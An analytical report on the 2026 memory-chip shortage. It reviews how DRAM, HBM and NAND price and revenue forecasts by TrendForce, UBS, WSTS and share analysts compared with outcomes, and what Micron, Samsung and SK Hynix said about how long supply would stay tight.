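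Demand from data centers was stronger than forecasters had assumed. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) attributes much of this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Ordinary processors (CPUs) coordinate those steps, so data centers were moving from about one CPU for every four AI chips toward one for each. Each CPU needs DDR5 or low-power memory, so AI was now adding directly to demand for conventional DRAM as well as HBM.

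High prices were also slow to reach shoppers. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) expected them to affect demand only after manufacturers had used up their cheaper stock. Phone makers had rushed out shipments before their costs rose. Counterpoint found that the phone market shrank by 3.1% in the first quarter, less than it had expected, but the market deteriorated sharply afterwards.

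### Why price rises slowed in the third quarter

In July TrendForce forecast a rise of 13–18% in conventional DRAM prices for the third quarter. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* (2026) gave 15–20% for DRAM, an upward revision. Both forecasts are close to the 20% Counterpoint had expected a quarter earlier. Choi was right in December about the timing, "from the second half of 2026", but he had expected prices to be far lower by then.

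The clearest cause was the consumer market, where PC and phone makers could not absorb much higher memory prices. According to TrendForce, notebooks containing the expensive memory were arriving in shops, and phone makers were raising retail prices and planning to build fewer phones. By August phone makers held 12–14 weeks of memory on average and were in less of a hurry to agree prices. Choi (2026), in *Memory Price Tracker and Forecast Aug 2026*, expected phone memory prices to rise by only about 10% in the quarter. In premium phones, DRAM had overtaken the main processor as the most expensive component.

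TrendForce also noted that prices were already high. From that level, a rise of 13–18% would add about as much to the price as the 40–50% jump that Counterpoint had forecast for the first quarter.

Price ceilings in long-term agreements held back server prices, and some suppliers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) predicted that most further increases would fall on memory bought outside these agreements, either by customers who had none or by customers who needed extra. An average can hide a wide gap between prices inside and outside the agreements. If increases were capped at 5% for half of all volume, an average rise of 15% would mean a rise of at least 25% for the other half.

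A shortage of server CPUs also eased the pressure on memory buyers somewhat. Cloud providers could not assemble servers fast enough to use the memory they had bought, so their DRAM stocks grew in the second quarter. They kept buying because they expected a worse shortage in 2027, when TrendForce first estimated that RDIMM supply would grow by only 15–20%. To save money, some switched from 96 GB and 128 GB modules to 32 GB and 64 GB ones.

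By the end of September, much of this still applied. Evertiq reported that TrendForce expected prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, partly because they had already risen sharply in earlier quarters. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same forecast, adds that price ranges in long-term agreements kept some sellers' increases below the market average. But CPUs were easier to get, and cloud providers were ordering more RDIMMs than the makers could supply. PC makers were still buying heavily despite weak notebook sales, because they feared they would have less memory in 2027.

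### When spot prices paused or fell

Spot prices stalled or slipped several times in 2026 while contract prices kept rising. After the 5% dip in spring, trading was subdued in June. Read reported in *Memory Spot Price Update* that buyers were refusing higher quotes and that mainstream DDR4 had gained just 0.28%. Prices slipped again in late November. 권 (2026) reported in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that on the 27th an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip averaged $42.71 and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip $60.33, each down just under 1% from the previous trading day.

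The spring dip brought consumers little relief. The research firm SigmaIntel found that the average price of a 16-gigabyte DDR4 module rose from $137 in the first quarter to $207 in the second, according to Wccftech's *Memory Shortages Have Destroyed The Consumer Segment As DRAM Prices Surge* (2026). Quarterly averages can hide a few weeks of falling prices.

Contract prices could rise through these pauses because they started so far below spot prices. In November 2025 Counterpoint put the spot price of DDR5 at around $1.50 per gigabit, while the server module that cost $450 under contract that quarter works out at $0.88 per gigabit. Sellers could cut the spot price by 5%, or even 20%, and still get far more than contract customers were paying, so they had plenty of room to raise contract prices at the next negotiation.

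That room has since shrunk. The November 2026 spot price of DDR5 is $3.77 per gigabit, about two and a half times the price a year before. If the server module cost $900 in the first quarter and its price then rose by the percentages TrendForce gives for conventional DRAM, it would cost about $1,770 to $1,990 by the end of the year, or $3.50 to $3.90 per gigabit. The comparison is rough because a server module also has extra chips for error correction. But it suggests that contract prices have mostly caught up with spot prices, and that a long fall in spot prices would now be a more serious warning than the dip in spring.

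The buyers also differ. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, large contracts depend on the cloud providers; early in the fourth quarter, some providers in China cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM not covered by long-term agreements, and North American providers quickly took the supply.

NAND flash has begun to return to its old pattern of falling demand and rising supply. Chinese cloud providers, short of AI chips and already holding large stocks, cut their orders for data-center drives by more than North American companies added. In late November TrendForce lowered its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in NAND contract prices from 15–20% to 8–13%. The smaller rise would leave prices at 3.1 to 3.6 times their late-2025 level. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for every type of NAND product to be falling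 from the second quarter, as makers produce 25–30% more over the year. The spot price of a NAND wafer had already dropped 3.18% in the latest count, on 23 November.

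## Share analysts' forecasts for the whole of 2026

On 28 January 2026, Jishnu and Ansari reported share analysts' forecasts of the three big memory makers' average prices for the whole year. For conventional DRAM, the analysts forecast prices 116% higher than in 2025 at Samsung, 78% higher at SK Hynix and 54% higher at Micron. For HBM, they forecast rises of only 8%, 1% and 22% respectively.

Within about two months, the forecasts for conventional DRAM were badly out of date. The HBM forecasts were much more accurate, largely because buyers had started agreeing 2026 prices in spring 2025, before the shortage.

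### The January consensus

Share analysts at banks and brokerages build financial models to estimate the shipments, prices and profits of the companies they follow. Visible Alpha, a data service owned by S&P Global, collects and averages their estimates. Investors call the average a consensus, but the analysts may disagree widely, and Jishnu and Ansari gave no range. The average can also lag behind the news, because it may include estimates that analysts have not updated for weeks.

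| Maker | Conventional DRAM, 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Rise | Rise for HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $0.36 | $0.79 | 116% | 8% |
| SK Hynix | $0.40 | $0.70 | 78% | 1% |
| Micron | about $0.69 | $1.06 | 54% | 22% |

The article describes these prices as revenue "per bit", but amounts of this size only make sense per gigabit (a billion bits). Micron's 2025 price is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

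Analysts have some reason to favor the companies they cover, because they need access to the managers and their own employers may want the companies' business. Any such bias would have made these forecasts too high.

### Yearly averages in an unusual year

In 2026 the yearly average price rose about as much as the year-end price, whereas in a steady climb the average rises much less. The average rose so much because prices had been low for the first nine months of 2025, which held down that year's average, and because the largest increases of 2026 came in the first half.

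TrendForce's reported and forecast rises in contract prices imply that the average price in 2026 will be roughly 4.0 to 4.5 times the 2025 average, and that the year-end price will be 3.8 to 4.4 times its level a year before. The comparison of averages sets the price in the last quarter of 2025 at 100 and assumes that the first three quarters of that year were all at the third-quarter level. The average is then about 76 for 2025 and roughly 305–335 for 2026.

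On the same scale, a 116% rise means a 2026 average of about 164. TrendForce had already forecast a price of 155–160 for the first quarter. The Samsung consensus therefore implied that prices over the rest of the year would average about 5% above that forecast. The first-quarter price turned out to be 193–198. If it had stayed there until December, the yearly average would have risen by more than 150%. The comparison is rough, because Samsung's revenue per bit also depends on which products it sells and when it signed its contracts.

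### Why the three makers' figures differed

Micron had the smallest forecast increase in percentage terms because it started from a much higher price. In dollars, the forecast increases were $0.43 per gigabit for Samsung, $0.37 for Micron and $0.30 for SK Hynix.

Micron's financial year also ends around the end of August. If the consensus forecast used that financial year, Micron's "2026" began in September 2025, before most of the price surge, and left out the last four months of 2026.

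The makers also raised prices at different speeds. In May, TrendForce (2026) reported that Samsung was seeking one steep increase for phone memory while SK Hynix appeared to prefer smaller steps. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* later attributed SK Hynix's slower price growth to long-term contracts. In January, analysts already had one quarter of evidence for these differences, as average DRAM selling prices had risen most at Samsung and least at Micron in late 2025.

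Micron moved out of last place in the first quarter of 2026, when its DRAM revenue grew 81.6%, compared with 93.4% at Samsung and 62.5% at SK Hynix, according to TrendForce. These figures include HBM, which slowed SK Hynix's growth.

### How the analysts caught up

The makers' quarterly results led analysts to make large revisions to their forecasts. After Micron reported in March, analysts raised their forecast of its DRAM revenue by 31% for the financial year and by 41% for the quarter then under way, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron beat the new forecast too. In *Micron postQ*, Ansari and Garg (2026) put DRAM revenue for the quarter to May 10.8% above consensus, and average DRAM prices a little over 60% above the previous quarter's. Revenue was 4.4 times that of a year earlier. Even if Micron had shipped 25% more memory, its average price would have been about 3.5 times as high.

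Visible Alpha (2026) reported that the consensus forecast on 30 March was for SK Hynix's revenue from conventional DRAM to grow 362% in 2026. Two months earlier, the consensus had been 78%. If shipments grew by a quarter, prices would have to rise about 270% for revenue to grow 362%.

Other forecasters had similar trouble. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reported in April that first-quarter prices had exceeded the "AI Stretch Case", which analysts had modeled as the upper limit. The same month, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the average DRAM price for the year would rise 125%. Contract prices for conventional DRAM had by then almost doubled in a single quarter, so the forecast left little room for further increases.

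By July, analysts' expectations for SK Hynix were too high. They expected its DRAM prices to be 212% higher than a year earlier, according to Visible Alpha (2026). SK Hynix then reported conventional DRAM revenue 9.7% below consensus, although it had shipped slightly more than expected, according to *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026). Its prices must therefore have been at least about 10% below the forecast. Analysts cut their estimate of its DRAM revenue for the year by 2.3%, a small change compared with the increases in the spring.

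### UBS's July revision

On 3 July the investment bank UBS raised its forecasts again, nearly doubling the rise in memory prices it expected in one quarter. The headline of Zafar (2026), *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*, could be misread to mean that UBS had doubled the price it expected.

| | Earlier forecast | July forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the third quarter | 17% | 32% |
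| Rise in the fourth quarter | 12% | 18% |
| Both quarters compounded | 31% | 56% |

The new forecast put the year-end price about 19% higher than the old one did.

UBS's forecasts for the first quarter were too low. The online broker TMGM reported that UBS expected DDR contract prices to rise about 62%, and AllMind AI's *UBS raises memory chip price targets as supply crunch deepens* reported that UBS later raised the figure to 72%. TrendForce's figure for conventional DRAM was 93–98%.

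UBS's July forecast was probably too high. TrendForce's latest estimate for the third quarter is a price rise of 13–18%. That may be too low, but the industry's total DRAM revenue grew only 24.5%. Part of the difference may be that UBS was forecasting DDR prices, which would leave out phone memory, whose price rose more slowly.

### Forecasts of memory revenue

*Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) forecast $295 billion in 2026 revenue from all memory, DRAM and NAND flash combined. It was the latest forecast available in January from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an association of chip companies that compiles the industry's sales figures, and was no more than eight weeks old. On 22 January, TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution Set to Drive Memory Market Revenue* (2026) forecast almost twice as much memory revenue for the year.

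TrendForce sharply raised its forecasts in spring in *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), as did WSTS in *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Gartner (2026) raised its forecast in August. IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026) and EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) report the latest WSTS figures, published at the start of December.

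| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Memory revenue in 2026 | Memory revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | WSTS | $295 billion | not given |
| January 2026 | TrendForce | $552 billion | $843 billion |
| Early 2026 | UBS | $566 billion | $788 billion |
| April 2026 | Gartner | $633 billion | $748 billion |
| May 2026 | TrendForce | $889 billion | over $1,280 billion |
| June 2026 | WSTS | $804 billion | $1,062 billion |
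| July 2026 | UBS | $992 billion | $1,700 billion |
| August 2026 | Gartner | $837 billion | $1,076 billion |
| December 2026 | WSTS | $1,020 billion | over $1,500 billion |

Zafar's article prints UBS's 2027 figure as "$1.7 billion", evidently a slip for trillion.

With a month of the year left, WSTS's estimate for 2026 is about 1.8 times TrendForce's January forecast and 3.5 times WSTS's own forecast of a year ago. UBS's July figure is within 3% of the WSTS estimate. Differences in what each forecaster counts explain little of the gaps, because their totals for 2025 were close, at about $235 billion for TrendForce, $230 billion for WSTS and $220 billion for Gartner.

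TrendForce's January forecast included $404 billion in DRAM revenue for 2026, an average of $101 billion a quarter. Revenue was $97 billion in the first quarter and totaled about $444 billion by the end of September, more than TrendForce had expected for the full year. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $637 billion, above the $619 billion that TrendForce forecast in May.

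TrendForce had expected DRAM prices to rise in every quarter of 2026. It was right that they would rise but misjudged the size of the increase, which it attributed in May to growing demand from AI agents. An agent's model stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it does not have to process the same text again, and the cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer. Makers could not ship much more memory in 2026, so the extra demand mostly raised prices. SK Hynix expected demand for DRAM, measured in bits, to grow by around 25% over the year, while TrendForce forecast in May that DRAM revenue would grow 303%.

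Even forecasts for the current quarter could be far off. DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 1Q 2026* predicted that the three big makers' combined memory revenue would grow 35% in the first quarter. It grew 77%, according to DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 2Q 2026*.

### Why HBM prices fell while other DRAM nearly doubled

Large buyers of HBM usually agree prices and volumes a year at a time. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opened talks for 2026 with the three makers in May 2025. Buyers had more bargaining power then, and the early prices for HBM3E in 2026 were well below those of 2025.

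The market turned in the third quarter of 2025. Makers could charge more for conventional DRAM at each quarterly negotiation, but much of their HBM was already committed at the old prices. They renegotiated some contracts, and in December 2025 TrendForce expected HBM3E to be slightly more expensive in 2026 than in 2025. The January consensus of small rises was consistent with that forecast.

In June TrendForce reported that HBM contract prices had fallen in 2026, but did not say by how much. The 1% rise forecast for SK Hynix may therefore be too high, though probably not by much, because its HBM prices in the second quarter were 6.1% above what analysts then expected.

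The price gap between HBM and conventional DRAM closed quickly. HBM3E had once cost four or five times as much as server DDR5. By June, TechInsights described HBM as selling at near price parity with conventional DRAM, even though each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity. According to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules began to bring in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter of 2026.

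This reversed the incentive that Jishnu and Ansari described in January, when they attributed the shortage to HBM's higher margins. By the end of June, Korean media were reporting that SK Hynix had slowed the conversion of production lines to HBM4 and was moving capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026).

SK Hynix, which sold the largest proportion of HBM, gained least from the price surge. Its share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 26% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose to 39%, according to Counterpoint figures in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

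### HBM prices for 2027

Talks over 2027 HBM supply began in the second quarter of 2026. The makers had a strong bargaining position because they could credibly threaten to produce less HBM now that conventional DRAM was more profitable. They wanted a wafer of HBM to earn as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM, and by 9 June the talks had stalled over the steep price increases this required, according to TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026).

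Reports of actual prices emerged in August. According to 박's *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (2026), the American investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show that SK Hynix had settled on about $4 per gigabit of HBM4 for Nvidia, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD, and that HBM for 2027 had sold out. Earlier rumors had put Nvidia's price below $3. Cantor's figures are secondhand, but they fit later ones. In October, 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) reported that Samsung was asking about $4, compared with about $1.50 for HBM3E. (The headline puts the HBM4 price at more than three times the HBM3E price, but these figures make it 2.7 times.) In November, TrendForce put HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 for 2027, according to EconoTimes.

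Forecasts of the average increase in 2027 vary widely. In late August, UBS expected about 79%, according to TrendForce's news desk, while TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gave a range of 70–140%. By October, TrendForce forecast 121%.

Part of any such increase comes from buyers moving to a more expensive product. Suppose HBM3E stays at $1.50 and HBM4 at $4, and HBM4 goes from 20% of sales to 75% (the shares are invented). The average price rises from $2.00 to about $3.38, or 69%, even though neither product's price changes.

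On 17 November, Nvidia said its commitments to suppliers had grown from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*. It expected its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to 71–72% the following quarter because it could not easily pass higher component costs on to customers whose orders it had already priced.

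## Micron said the shortage would last beyond 2026

Micron is the third-largest DRAM maker. On 17 December 2025 its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that he expected the DRAM and NAND flash markets to stay tight "through and beyond calendar 2026". He and two other Micron executives told journalists the same thing in January. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast looks right for DRAM, but less clearly so for NAND flash. Micron no longer names a year when it expects the shortage to end.

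### From the December call to Davos

In early January, Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told CNBC at CES, an electronics trade show in Las Vegas, that demand far exceeded what Micron could supply and, by the company's estimate, what the whole industry could. Micron broke ground on a $100 billion production site in New York on 16 January. Soon afterwards, Manish Bhatia, who runs the company's operations, said in an interview that the shortage had accelerated over the past quarter and would last beyond 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026). *Micron CEO Calls Memory 'Key Enabler' Of AI* (Sen, 2026) reported that Mehrotra told CNBC from Davos on 20 January that Micron was expanding but that construction had a "long lead time".

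These interviews added little evidence for the December forecast, because all three men spoke for the company that made it. Phone makers' plans gave it some independent support. The Edge Singapore relayed a Chinese report that Xiaomi, Oppo and Transsion were cutting their 2026 shipment targets because of memory costs, Oppo by as much as 20%.

### Half to two-thirds of what customers wanted

Mehrotra told an analyst on Micron's December call that "in the medium term" the company could meet only about 50% to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers, according to the transcript published by MarketBeat (2025).

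The gap Mehrotra described is far bigger than the 10% that TrendForce's Avril Wu estimated for the whole industry. Both estimates could be right, because Mehrotra was talking about several large customers, probably among those whose needs were growing fastest, and about future orders as well as current ones. Some of those customers may also have inflated their orders. His figure is good evidence that Micron was short of memory, but it doesn't measure the shortage across the industry.

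Taken at face value, it made "beyond 2026" a cautious forecast. Suppose a customer wants 150 units and gets 100, and Micron increases deliveries to that customer by 20% a year, the rate it expected for its total shipments in 2026. The customer gets 120 units after one year, 144 after two and 173 after three, so it stays short for more than two years even if its needs never grow. A customer that wants 200 units and gets 100 would wait almost four years.

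Micron's other evidence was that its HBM for 2026 was sold out, which left it little freedom to move wafers to conventional DRAM that year. MarketBeat reported that Micron's management said in March that it would not move production back and forth just because prices changed, since AI systems need HBM and other DRAM in matching amounts. But the HBM agreements covered only 2026, so they were not evidence that the shortage would last into 2027.

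The argument for a longer shortage was that factory space was limited. Micron had no new fab due to open in 2026, and it expected most of its DRAM growth that year to come from moving existing production lines to 1-gamma, a newer manufacturing process that fits more memory on each wafer. Chief financial officer Mark Murphy told analysts that there was "no near-term solution". Only a drop in demand could have ended Micron's shortage in 2026, but its customers were asking for more memory.

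### When the new fabs will produce memory

Micron is on or slightly ahead of its January construction schedule. The updated dates below come from its June and September results calls.

| Site | Timetable in January 2026 | Latest timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Tongluo, Taiwan (purchased plant) | output in the second half of 2027 | meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first fab | first wafers in mid-2027 | unchanged |
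| Idaho, second fab | operational by the end of 2028 | first wafers in late 2028 |
| New York, first fab | supply from 2030 | first wafers in 2030 |

A new fab takes a long time to go from first wafers to useful output because it usually opens with only part of its equipment. Engineers then install more machines and reduce the share of faulty chips, while customers test samples before placing large orders. Mehrotra said in September that output becomes more meaningful "starting a few quarters after initial output" (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). If a few quarters means three, the first Idaho fab will begin adding meaningful supply in spring 2028 and the second in the second half of 2029. This fits the warning from Micron executives that meaningful new supply may not begin arriving until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*).

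The Taiwan plant should ease the shortage sooner than the first Idaho fab, because Micron expects to ship substantial amounts of product from Taiwan around the time Idaho produces its first wafers. Micron bought the Taiwan site from the chipmaker Powerchip for $1.8 billion. It came with 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, the dust-free space in which chips are made, and Micron has started building a second cleanroom of similar size there.

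According to Finviz (2026), Micron plans four fabs in New York as part of an effort to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, but the first will not produce wafers until 2030. The site therefore cannot help ease the present shortage unless the shortage lasts into the next decade.

Two other projects add less to supply than they might seem to. Micron's new plant in Singapore should start packaging HBM in early 2027, but packaging stacks finished DRAM chips and does not produce more of them. An extension to its Japanese DRAM fab should start production in late 2028. *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026), a report on the September call, says the extension is meant to support the move to newer manufacturing processes.

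### How the expected end moved

In March, Micron was meeting only about half to two-thirds of key customers' demand, Mehrotra said in an interview reported by Value the Markets' *Micron (NASDAQ* (2026). The share had not improved in three months, even though Micron's revenue had grown by about 75% in one quarter.

Micron extended its forecast by a year in June. According to a transcript of that month's results call, *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Mehrotra expected DRAM and NAND flash to stay tight beyond 2027. He thought supply would improve gradually in 2028 but could not say when it would catch up with demand. He blamed long construction times, a lack of skilled construction workers, permits and the need for more power. Each new manufacturing process was also increasing the memory per wafer by less than the one before, so makers needed more wafers and cleanroom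 space to increase output at the same rate.

By the end of September, Mehrotra expected supply to be "much tighter" relative to demand in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and still saw no date for a return to balance. He and Scott DeBoer, Micron's president and chief technology officer, repeated this at a company event in November, according to *“存储紧张看不到头”* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网. Mehrotra added that customers wanted more memory over the next five years than Micron could promise them.

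Micron's forecast of a longer shortage must come mainly from higher expectations of demand, because its outlook for supply had improved. Those expectations are much harder for an outsider to check than a construction schedule. Micron's timetable showed no delays at its own fabs, and the Taiwan plant was scheduled about a quarter earlier than before. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow around 20% in 2026, and by September it expected growth in the mid-20s.

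Even Micron's supply figure is in some doubt, because it is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's estimate that third-quarter shipments grew 4%. If Counterpoint's estimate is more accurate, supply has been weaker than Micron thinks, and weak supply explains some of the tightness that Micron attributes to demand.

### Revenue and investment

Micron's revenue quadrupled in three quarters. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 57% to 87%.

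| Micron's financial quarter | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | $13.6 billion | 56.8% |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $23.9 billion | about 75% |
| March to May 2026 | $41.5 billion | 84.9% |
| June to early September 2026 | $54.2 billion | 87.0% |
| September to early December 2026 (Micron's forecast) | $61.5 billion | not given here |

The summer quarter had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week rose about 21% that quarter, compared with 31% for total revenue, and Micron's forecast implies a further 22% rise in the autumn. Weekly revenue growth has therefore not slowed, and the apparent slowdown in the table's totals comes from the extra week.

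Most of the increase in revenue came from higher prices. Between March and May, Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% from the previous quarter, but the company shipped only a few percent more memory. Its total revenue for the same quarter a year earlier was $9.3 billion (Micron, 2026).

Micron's investment also rose, but more slowly than its revenue. In December the company raised its planned capital spending for the financial year from $18 billion to about $20 billion. In March it raised the plan to more than $25 billion, above the $22.4 billion analysts had expected, and said spending would rise by more than another $10 billion the following year, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). MarketBeat attributed the March increase to the Taiwan plant and to expansion in the United States.

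Those March figures implied spending of over $35 billion in the year to summer 2027. By September Micron planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of that year and more in the second, for a total of at least $50 billion. Most of the increase is for buildings, which have to come before the machines, so much of this spending will not add to memory output until 2028 or later.

If revenue stayed at the $61.5 billion a quarter that Micron forecast for the autumn, $50 billion would be about a fifth of a year's revenue. On the December call, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri said Micron usually has a share of 35% in mind. The company evidently has more money than it plans to spend on new fabs. It intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly through buybacks, with larger payouts starting on 9 December 2026.

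### Micron's interest in a long shortage

A buyer who expects memory to be scarce for years will accept a higher price, sign a longer contract and pay part of it in advance. Micron was negotiating contracts of this kind when it made its December forecast. It called them strategic customer agreements in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) and said that, unlike its earlier long-term agreements, they contained specific commitments over several years.

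| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum revenue under contract | about $100 billion | about $150 billion |
| Customers' deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |

Most of the June agreements with data-center and consumer companies run until the end of 2030. They are "take-or-pay" contracts, which require customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take delivery. S&P Global reported that about $18 billion of the $22 billion committed by June was in cash deposits, which Micron could use freely, and the rest was in letters of credit. By September, customers had committed to buy more than 75% of what Micron would make in 2027, and most of its talks were about 2028.

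The contracts are better evidence of demand than ordinary orders, because a customer that inflated a take-or-pay order would have to pay a lot for memory it didn't need if Micron delivered everything. The customers are also in a good position to judge their own needs. But they could be wrong about how much AI computing they will sell in 2029, and some may have committed to too much because they feared being left without memory.

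The minimum revenue is also small compared with Micron's current sales. The minimum is $150 billion over more than four years, which equals about two and a half quarters of revenue at the current $61.5 billion a quarter. Micron calculates the minimum from the lowest volumes and prices the contracts allow, and expects to earn well above that amount.

The price terms suggest that Micron was less sure about the future than it sounded in public. The largest agreements signed by June generally had a ceiling at the market price of that spring and a floor for the whole term. Micron gave up the gains from any later price rise on those products in return for protection against a fall, and the floor was high enough to keep its margins well above the peak of any past boom. A company certain of a shortage through 2030 would have had little use for the floor. Insuring against a fall is sensible in an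 industry where prices have collapsed before, but it means that Micron allowed for the possibility that the shortage would end well before the contracts did.

Micron also has some control over whether its forecast comes true, because building less would prolong the shortage. On the December call, C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Murphy that the company's spending plans looked "very conservative" for such a strong market. Murphy answered that cleanrooms take time to build and that Micron had brought forward equipment orders and sped up construction in Idaho. Construction times and deliberate restraint could both explain the spending plans. Micron could hardly have opened a fab in 2026 without starting it years earlier, but it also kept promising investors "discipline", which in this industry means not building so much that prices fall.

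However, Micron could see its customers' orders, their requests for 2027 and 2028, and the prices they were accepting, which outside forecasters could not. This information helped it predict the direction of the market more than the size of the change. In December it forecast revenue of $18.7 billion for the next quarter and took in $23.9 billion, 28% more. In March it forecast $33.5 billion and took in $41.5 billion, 24% more. Companies often set forecasts they expect to beat, so Micron may have been less surprised than these gaps suggest. But nothing in these results suggests that Micron was exaggerating the boom to frighten buyers.

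### Has the shortage ended?

By early December 2026, none of the three signs that the shortage was ending had appeared for DRAM. Contract prices were still rising, and Micron was still turning away orders, judging by Mehrotra's remarks in November. Murphy described inventories in September as "extremely tight". Micron's DRAM stock was below 120 days' worth in both late 2025 and May 2026. That limit is much higher than TrendForce's industry figure of two to four weeks for October 2025, but a company's accounts include unfinished wafers, which spend months in the factory and cannot be sold yet.

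Micron's claim that DRAM would stay short beyond 2026 is therefore almost certain to prove right. It was also the easiest of its forecasts to get right, because Micron had no new fab opening before mid-2027. Its later forecast, that 2027 and 2028 will be tighter than 2026, is much bolder. It will also be harder to judge from Micron's sales, because the take-or-pay contracts require customers to keep paying for the agreed volumes even if they no longer need them. A better test will be the one-fourth of its contract revenue that has no fixed pricing terms and follows the market, and its sales outside the agreements.

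NAND flash will provide an earlier test. Micron expects it to stay in short supply through 2027 and 2028, while TrendForce expects contract prices to fall from the first quarter of 2027. The two roughly agree about supply, since Micron expects industry shipments to grow by about 25% in 2027, close to TrendForce's forecast for output. They disagree mostly about demand. Data-center drives brought in over two-thirds of Micron's NAND revenue in the summer, so its orders are a poor guide to demand for NAND in phones, PCs and memory cards, which use much of what data centers don't. If TrendForce is right, Micron's original December forecast will have been only barely true for NAND, and its longer forecasts from June and September will have been wrong.

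## Samsung and SK Hynix on supply in 2026 and 2027

Samsung and SK Hynix influence memory supply more than Micron does, because together they took 68% of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025. In January 2026 both described a severe shortage, but neither said what year it would end. Samsung said only that supply would grow slowly in 2026 and 2027. By late October, Samsung expected memory to stay tight in 2028, and SK Hynix expected the shortage to last through 2030.

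### The January statements

TM Roh, Samsung's co-chief executive, runs the division that makes its phones, televisions and home appliances, so he spoke as a buyer of memory. "As this situation is unprecedented, no company is immune to its impact," he told Reuters on 5 January, as quoted in Wccftech's *No One Can Escape Memory Shortages, Says Samsung's Co-CEO*. He said some effect on product prices was "inevitable" and that Samsung was working with partners on longer-term ways to limit it.

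Roh had a reason to prepare customers for higher prices, but his division was in fact under financial pressure. Samsung's mobile profit fell 10% to 1.9 trillion won in the last quarter of 2025, while its chip profit rose 470% to 16.4 trillion won, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Samsung sees acute chip shortage persisting, warns of mobiles headwind* (2026).

On Samsung's results call of 29 January, memory executive Kim Jaejune expected "a significant shortage of memory products across the board" to continue "for the time being". He expected supply to expand only to a limited extent in 2026 and 2027, while AI demand stayed strong. Samsung had so little stock that it planned to ship only a few percent more DRAM in the first quarter than in the previous one, according to Futurum Group's *Samsung Electronics Q4 FY 2025 Highlights AI-Driven Memory Strength*.

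On its call the same day, SK Hynix said that its DRAM inventory had fallen in the previous quarter and would fall further in the second half of 2026, and that most customers were "continuously requesting an increase in supply", according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2026). TrendForce's *SK hynix Flags Ongoing DRAM Tightness in 2H26, NAND at Similar Levels* (2026) adds that the company was shipping its output to customers immediately.

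SK Hynix also forecast that in 2026 demand would grow by just over 20% for DRAM and by a high-teens percentage for NAND flash, Digital Today reported. The company said the industry's limited capacity would hold growth to those rates, so these were in effect forecasts of supply.

### How the forecasts lengthened

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Samsung | supply growth limited in 2026 and 2027 |
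| 29 January | SK Hynix | DRAM inventory to fall further in the second half of 2026 |
| March | SK Group's chairman | shortage could last until about 2030 |
| July | SK Hynix's chief executive | 2027 would be the worst year |
| July | Samsung | 2027 tighter than 2026, shortage through 2028 |
| 28 October | SK Hynix | shortage through 2030 |
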